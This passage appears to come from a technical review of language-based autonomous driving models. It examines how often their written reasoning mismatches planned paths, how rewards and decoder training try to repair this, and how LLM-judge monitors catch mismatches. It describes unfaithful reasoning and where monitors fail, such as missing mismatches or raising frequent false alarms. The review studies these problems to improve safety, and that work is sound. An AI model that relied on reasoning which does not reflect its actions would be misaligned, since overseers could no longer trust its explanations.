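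In the CARLA trials by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for every obstacle when it used its own text, so any weak plans did not prevent it from stopping. But in the reconstructed streets, repeated planning failed to prevent most of the collisions with the added vehicle. The two tests differ in their graphics, their obstacles and the car's approach, and neither study explains why the results differ.

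Cercola and colleagues' figures show that replanning does not guarantee safety, but they do not establish the paper's claim that the failure gets worse when the model can replan. The open-loop rate of 58.1% covers single plans in CARLA, while the closed-loop rate of about 80% covers complete runs on reconstructed streets and includes collisions that also happened in the unedited scenes. A fair comparison would use the same scenes and count the same kind of event.

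The model was also much slower than the version for cars, taking 2.3 seconds to produce six candidate paths. A simulator can pause for that long, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 32 meters.

### Cars that use related models

Several companies now use driving models with a language component, or models derived from them, on public roads. The companies differ in how much language their cars use and in what else checks the planned path.

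The Mercedes-Benz CLA has the closest link to the models in these tests. According to Electrek, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang said it would be the first production car to ship with NVIDIA's entire driving software, including Alpamayo's reasoning. Its US launch was planned for the first quarter of 2026. The driving system is Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road at all times.

NVIDIA says this software runs two systems in parallel. An end-to-end system that includes Alpamayo does the main driving, and a more conventional system with safety-certified perception and planning serves as a safeguard. The product description does not specify which version of Alpamayo the CLA uses or whether the model's text affects the car's path, so the downloadable models' error rates cannot be assumed to apply to the CLA.

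The Chinese carmaker XPENG still calls its second-generation driving system a VLA, but says it removes "intermediate language-based translation layers" and turns perception directly into driving decisions. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout to September 22, 2026. The company describes the system in its passenger cars as supervised. It plans to use the model in a robotaxi, with a fully autonomous service by 2027, according to S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou*.

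If such a system produces no reasoning text before it plans, it cannot make a reasoning-to-action error. It can still misjudge the scene or brake too late, and engineers have no explanation to help them tell these failures apart.

Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, launched its i8 with a VLA in July 2025. 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches* presents this as a step from systems that imitate driving behavior to systems that understand intentions. Researchers are less certain that language has improved control. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *MindVLA-U1* that driving VLAs have often planned worse than models without language, which they attribute to the way developers connect reasoning, information over time and control. But in the KITScenes LongTail tests, most of the reasoning models planned better than those without written reasoning.

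Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a VLM, trained using Google's Gemini, that helps the company's driverless robotaxis interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a lane that is physically clear, for example, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A second component combines camera, radar and lidar data for fast reactions. Both components feed a decoder that produces the path, and a separate layer in the car then checks that path.

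Waymo lists "rationales" and text tokens among the elements of its model in a 2026 presentation, but this does not show that its cars write explanations while driving. The company reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure measures the performance of the whole vehicle, including its extra sensors and checks, so it is weak evidence of how often the VLM is wrong.

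Such checks could prevent some of the crashes in the simulations, where the driving models had no second system to overrule them. A check with its own radar or lidar could reject a path that runs into a stopped car. It might be less useful against phantom obstacles, because a car stopping on an empty road would not hit anything the sensors detect. To reject the stop, the check would need to recognize that there is no reason for it. This is an inference from the general design, since the companies have not published tests of their safeguards against these errors.

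### What investigators have attributed to these errors

No regulator or company appears to have publicly attributed a crash or stall on the road to a driving model's false text, faulty written reasoning or failure to follow its stated maneuver.

In the best-known current investigation, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead it to seek a recall. Transport Topics reports that the concern is whether the system detects when its cameras' visibility is degraded and warns the driver. This is a different problem from scene hallucination and reasoning-to-action errors, and a car with no language model could have it too.

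False braking alone is not evidence of scene hallucination in a VLA, because a car may also brake on an empty road when a conventional detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, a map contains the wrong speed limit, or a radar reflection looks like a vehicle. To attribute the braking to a driving VLA's text, investigators would need the text, the images and the planned path from the moments before the car braked. They would also need to rerun the model with different text to find out whether the false statement caused the braking or merely accompanied it.

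The lack of cases attributed to these errors is only weak evidence that they are rare on the road. In a supervised car, the driver may take over before a bad plan causes a crash, and a short unnecessary stop may never be reported to a regulator. Even after a crash, investigators could not tell from the footage and the car's movements alone whether the model had missed the hazard or had written "stop" but kept driving.

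## Tests of repairs in training and at run time

A repair can also test a diagnosis. If retraining only the action decoder makes a model brake for obstacles, the rest of the network must already have supplied enough information about them. Researchers have tried to repair driving models by changing the rewards in training, retraining or steering the decoder, tying the path to a stated decision, and checking each plan before the car follows it.

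### Rewards for consistent reasoning

The reinforcement learning in *Alpamayo-R1* includes a reward for agreement between the reasoning trace and the path. Software converts the path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and searches the trace for the intended maneuver. The reward is 1 if the movements match the maneuver in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software recognizes no maneuver in the trace. Two other rewards cover the quality of the path and the quality of the reasoning, which a large reasoning model grades from 0 to 5 against a reference trace.

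For each scene, the model produces a group of outputs. An output with total reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where r̄ is the group's average reward. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. Outsiders later found low agreement in the released models. In the KITScenes LongTail tests, all four actions matched in 15.9% of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs, while human annotators found that 74 of 100 reliable traces matched their paths. The 37% compares a model before and after training by NVIDIA's own measure, so these results don't refute it. If the gain is relative, it could be a rise from 40% to 55% or from 60% to 82%.

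Outside comparisons of Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 have mixed results. Version 1.5 responded more strongly to rewritten text but did not steer to the stated side more often. R1 probably had no reinforcement learning, but the two models differ in more than their rewards, so the comparisons do not isolate its effect.

The rule behind the reward may be too crude. Yu and colleagues rebuilt it from NVIDIA's description, and their version missed 17 of 26 mismatches, so it would have rewarded them. The original rule may work better. If NVIDIA trained version 1.5 with a similar rule, the test was also hard, because training would already have removed many of the mismatches the rule could detect.

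Some of the gain from NVIDIA's training method could also be lost because the method works on the path that the language model writes as tokens, while the car uses the path from the separate decoder. The decoder can bypass the trace, since each of its layers has access to the images and ego history as well as the trace, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes.

The reward also doesn't distinguish between a model that makes its path follow its text and one that writes text to fit a path it would have planned anyway. Chembu and colleagues suspect that this reward weakened Alpamayo 1.5's causal reasoning. They propose rewarding models for dismissing irrelevant objects and for answering counterfactual questions consistently.

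Foutter and colleagues reward the whole chain from the scene to the path. Their critic, Pinocchio, judges the five links listed earlier between the scene, the description, the justification, the maneuver and the path. For each link (u, v), it estimates the probability c(u, v) that the two parts are consistent. The main part of the reward is

−ADE + Σ log c(u, v)

The sum of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the product of the five probabilities, so a single improbable link lowers it sharply. If every link has a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53, but it falls to −2.72 if one link drops to 0.1.

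To train the critic, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the links in thousands of traces, some of which they had deliberately corrupted. Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link. Pinocchio, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on new examples.

The researchers then used different rewards to train copies of one planner on scenes from the United States and tested the copies on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

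| Training | Consistent overall | Path error (ADE) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward that tests swapped reasoning | 43.9% | 4.20 m |
| Reward for resembling expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The paper's reported gains of 4% and 18% are differences in percentage points, from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%. The smaller gain is uncertain because Gemini graded the final results, which may have favored a critic trained on Gemini's labels. Rewarding path accuracy alone raised consistency by almost 16 points, which suggests that some mismatches disappear when a model plans better.

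Pinocchio improved the links to the path the most. The justification matched the path in 71.1% of outputs, compared with 64.8% for the planner rewarded for resembling expert reasoning. But the description matched the scene in 69.2% of outputs, compared with 76.9% for that planner. The critic was also less accurate at judging the links near the scene than those near the path.

A planner that works directly from the images can pass all five checks, so passing does not prove faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must pass, but their proof assumes that each step a model derives from the previous one is also consistent with it. Hallucination breaks this assumption. If a model invents a pedestrian and stops for that reason, its reasoning did produce the path, but its description does not match the scene. Passing is therefore necessary only for reasoning that is both faithful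 and true.

The researchers also tested both models on 66 German scenes into which Gemini had painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The Pinocchio planner's text and path were both appropriate and properly connected in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to about five scenes and three scenes.

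### Teaching or steering the decoder to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues tried to teach RecogDrive to react to obstacles they had inserted into driving scenes. They first checked whether reinforcement learning could do this by sampling 32 paths in each of 300 edited scenes from a version trained only to imitate human drivers. In 73.7% of the scenes, the 32 paths provided no learning signal. When all 32 paths hit the pedestrian and get the same reward, every advantage Aᵢ is zero.

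Only 1.3% of the groups, or about four scenes, would have reinforced a safe path. If every sampled path had the same independent chance p of providing one, the share of groups with at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

This equals 1.3% when p is about 0.04%, or one path in 2,400. Reinforcement learning can make a behavior more common, but this model almost never produced it in the first place.

The researchers therefore calculated paths for the model to copy. They kept the route of the recorded drive and changed only the speed, so that the car would stop one meter before the obstacle. For a car at speed v₀ with a distance Δs to that point, the deceleration is

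a = min(v₀² / (2Δs), 8 m/s²)

A car traveling at 36 km/h with an obstacle 20 meters ahead has 19 meters to stop, so it brakes at 2.6 meters per second squared. The model trained on 11,742 such examples. In another 11,742, the same kinds of objects were beside the route and the target was the original path, so that the model would not learn to brake whenever an object was pasted in. Each round of training also included 11,742 unedited scenes.

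Training updated only the action decoder, for 276 steps, and kept the vision-language model frozen. The safety change ΔP, averaged over all objects and look-ahead times, rose from +0.5 to +41.4 points. The score for routine driving fell slightly, from 86.2 to 86.0, mainly because the car made slightly less progress.

The new behavior also extended beyond the training examples. ΔP rose from +0.1 to +28.1 when the way was blocked by standing animals, which were not in the training data. In real scenes with a stationary vehicle ahead and a falsified speed, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, so the model had learned more than how to detect pasted graphics.

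These results suggest that RecogDrive had information about the obstacle but lacked a response to it. The frozen network's output must have contained enough information to distinguish a blocked route from a clear one, although the decoder may have learned to extract it during the extra training. The test does not show whether the same repair would work for the Alpamayo models. It also did not involve reasoning text, and a decoder trained this way could brake for a pedestrian while the text still described a clear road.

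Cercola and colleagues left every part of Alpamayo 1.5 unchanged but added a correction to each step in which its decoder turns noise into a path:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ, tₖ; c) − ηₖ · ∇E(xₖ; s)

Here xₖ is the unfinished path, v is the direction the decoder predicts from its usual inputs c, and Δt is the step size. The energy E is a penalty that grows as the path becomes less safe given the signal s, which contains the obstacle's position and length. Its gradient ∇E points toward a higher penalty, so subtracting it pushes the path toward safety. The factor ηₖ sets the strength of the push, which is greatest halfway through the process.

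The term that makes the car brake is proportional to a weighted average of

sp(rᵢ − d_safe)²

where rᵢ is the distance covered by point i of the path, d_safe is the farthest safe stopping position, and sp is a smooth version of max(0, ·). A path that stops before d_safe gets almost no penalty. Further terms discourage speeding up, reversing and jerky motion.

Steering with the obstacle's exact position reduced the share of paths entering the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5%. All remaining failures occurred at 8 meters, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. At six new sites, the share fell from 65.0% to 6.0%. On real drives, steering lowered the planned distance's correlation with the car's speed from 0.65 to 0.18 and raised its correlation with the distance to the object from 0.01 to 0.68.

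The decoder can therefore produce a stopping path when it is steered strongly enough. Cercola and colleagues argue that choosing the best of six unsteered paths would often have failed, because all six entered the obstacle's space in 21.5% of the real scenes. This is hard to reconcile with their report that only 2.5% of individual paths did so in the real drives. If all six paths fail in 21.5% of scenes, at least 21.5% of all paths must fail.

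The method depends on an accurate estimate of the obstacle's position. Suppose the obstacle's near edge is 18 meters ahead of the car's rear axle. If the car extends 4 meters forward from the axle and the safety buffer is 1 meter, d_safe is 13 meters. A detector that overestimates the distance by 5 meters raises d_safe to 18 meters, and the car could then plan to stop with its front 4 meters past the obstacle's near edge.

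The researchers therefore tried to estimate the distance from Alpamayo's own stored visual states. At the new sites, a simple readout that averaged over the image reduced the failure rate from 65.0% to 28.6%. Another, which preserved where things were in the image, reduced it to 11.7%, close to the 6.0% achieved with exact positions. But the detector stopped working when the researchers moved from CARLA to reconstructions of real streets. After retraining on those images, it still had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a moving one. The successful closed-loop tests avoided this problem because the researchers supplied the exact position and kept the steering on throughout.

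They also used the reasoning trace to trigger interventions. One visual detector alone caught 71% of hazards and intervened needlessly in 11% of ordinary cases. Also intervening whenever the trace contained a call for caution raised these figures to 87% and 18%. Adding the trace to a better detector raised the share of hazards caught by only 0.9 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 16.7 points. The trace contained some useful evidence, but much of it was already available from the images.

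### Making the path follow a decision

*Commit2Drive* connects the path to a short decision rather than a full explanation. The model chooses to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target, such as a final speed of 3 meters per second. The paper uses a fixed rule to classify paths by decision. A path that ends below 0.5 meters per second counts as stopping, and one whose speed changes by more than 1 meter per second counts as slowing or accelerating.

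The decision reaches the planner as a code from a lookup table, combined with the target and the car's current speed. The code contains none of the language model's internal states. The planner also receives its usual information about the scene, so it could still learn to ignore the decision. Ordinary training data would encourage this because each scene has only one recorded decision, which the planner can often predict from the images.

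To prevent this, the developers paired each scene with several safe and legal decisions and a different path for each, so the images alone cannot determine the path. This raises the mutual information I(a; d | x) between the path a and the decision d, given the scene x. It is zero if the scene fully determines the decision. With four equally likely decisions that each require a different path, it is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

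Commit2Drive improved the link it targeted, between the stated decision and the planned motion. On the same validation frames, its stated decision differed from its planned speed in 0.4% of cases, compared with 66.4% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. When researchers forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's path followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. The forced-decision result is much stronger evidence than agreement alone that the decision influences the path.

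Removing the alternative paths from training raised the mismatch rate in closed-loop driving from 2.0% to 25.0%, more than removing any other component did. The result supports the idea that models' actions don't follow their text partly because ordinary training does little to make the actions depend on it.

Commit2Drive improved driving much less than it improved the planner's consistency with the model's decisions. It scored 78.50 in CARLA, compared with 73.24 for MindDrive on the same computer and 78.04 in MindDrive's own paper. When hand-written rules for red lights and imminent collisions could override the model's decisions, Commit2Drive's score on ten routes fell slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57.

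The car's actual motion also differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the model replaced most of each plan before the car could complete it. With SimLingo, the car's motion differed from the stated decision in only 21.0% of frames, although the plans differed from it in 49.3%. Binding each plan to its text therefore does not guarantee that the text predicts what the car will do over the next few seconds. Commit2Drive's training also aims to bind only the speed decision, so it does not cover the direction of travel or the reasons given for a decision.

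Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, tried to improve the decision itself. Their model first writes a timeline of speed, steering and lane changes for the next 6.4 seconds. It can then plan the path immediately, or first predict what would happen if it followed the timeline and revise the timeline. For example, it might change "accelerate toward the intersection" to "slow down and yield".

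The researchers selected training examples by generating paths from the model's own timelines and from timelines based on what the human driver did. They kept scenes in which the driver's timeline gave a better path, since the model's decision was probably the problem there. A larger model then wrote an explanation of what was wrong with that decision.

The table shows the path error in meters for the best of six sampled paths and for their average. None of these versions had route information.

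| Version | Best of six | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| Timeline, then path | 0.84 | 1.62 |
| Same, with extra training on the selected scenes | 0.79 | 1.50 |
| Revision when the model chooses | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Revision blocked | 0.79 | 1.49 |
| Revision forced every time | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Driver's timeline supplied | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The paper's main figures, up to 17.6% lower path error and 20.5% fewer collisions, come from comparisons with the path-only model. The best-of-six error was only about 3% lower than that of a model that had extra training on the selected scenes but did not learn to revise, and the average error was higher. Much of the benefit therefore came from the timelines and the choice of training scenes.

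Supplying the driver's timeline nearly halved the error, which shows that this model's path depends strongly on its stated decision. The improvement probably overstates the possible gain from better reasoning, because the timeline came from the driver's future path and contained details that were unavailable to the model, such as when the driver braked.

Forcing the model to revise every decision made both the decisions and the paths worse. When revision was optional, the model revised in only 14.8% of cases, and its training examples of revision always began with a decision that needed changing. When forced to revise a good decision, the model probably often replaced it with a worse one and then planned a path based on that.

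### Checking each plan while the car drives

A monitor can look for mismatches without changing the driving model. Yu and colleagues built one that checks whether the planned path carries out the stated maneuver, rather than comparing several captions of the same image as another method does. A second model receives the trace, the path and the path's position relative to the lane, and scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

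The researchers tested it on the 100 Alpamayo 1.5 outputs whose traces people had judged reliable. The table shows how well four judge models detected the 26 mismatches, and the median time per check.

| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
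| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The lane information mattered. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms, partly because it mistook bends in the road for maneuvers. Some errors remained even with the lane information. For example, the judges had no measurements of the gap to the vehicle ahead, so they guessed from the car's own speed whether it was keeping its distance.

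Only Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing an answer, came close to checking ten plans per second, and it raised the most false alarms. A slower judge could check only some of the plans; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would check about one in 38.

Detecting danger is harder than detecting mismatches. The monitor with Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. At ten plans per second, a false-alarm rate of 20% would mean about two false alarms a second. The false-alarm rate may be lower in ordinary driving, because the researchers chose the examples for variety. Two simpler monitors that ignored the text did worse. One raised an alarm whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It caught 4 unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms.

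Waiting for two alarms in a row would avoid reacting to brief errors. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, waiting raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. The test used only recorded plans, so it is unknown whether braking or replanning after an alarm would make the car safer.

### When the path follows false text

Closer coupling between text and path makes the reasoning more informative, but it also gives false reasoning more control over the car. Let h be the share of scenes in which the text calls for a bad maneuver, and g the share in which a planner that ignores the text would plan badly. If the path follows the text in a share κ of scenes, regardless of whether the text is right, the overall rate of bad plans is

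κ · h + (1 − κ) · g

Raising κ helps only if h is smaller than g, which seems to depend on the model. When Wagner and colleagues ran the stated actions through a simple motion model, AutoVLA's planning score rose but the Alpamayo models' scores fell. *Commit2Drive* reports that when MindDrive's decision and path disagreed on the validation frames, the decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. Forcing the path to follow the decisions without first improving them would probably have made MindDrive drive worse.

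False text caused crashes in CARLA, which shows the danger of coupling a model's actions to its text when the text is wrong. Forced revisions in Counterfactual VLA caused a similar problem, although no one had inserted false text.

Coupling can also work in only one direction. The energy in the steering method by Cercola and colleagues can make the car stop earlier but does not push it to go faster, so a false report of a clear road could not cancel braking for an obstacle that another detector had found. But a report of a phantom pedestrian could still stop the car if the text were allowed to trigger the steering. The added false alarms in their test suggest that unnecessary stops could be a considerable problem.

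Tight coupling also makes a consistency monitor less useful. In a model like Commit2Drive, text and path almost always agree. If the model wrongly identifies the road as clear, it can both decide to accelerate and produce an accelerating path, so the monitor would find no mismatch. A separate check has to compare the model's account with the road. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, people did this before the monitor received any of the traces.
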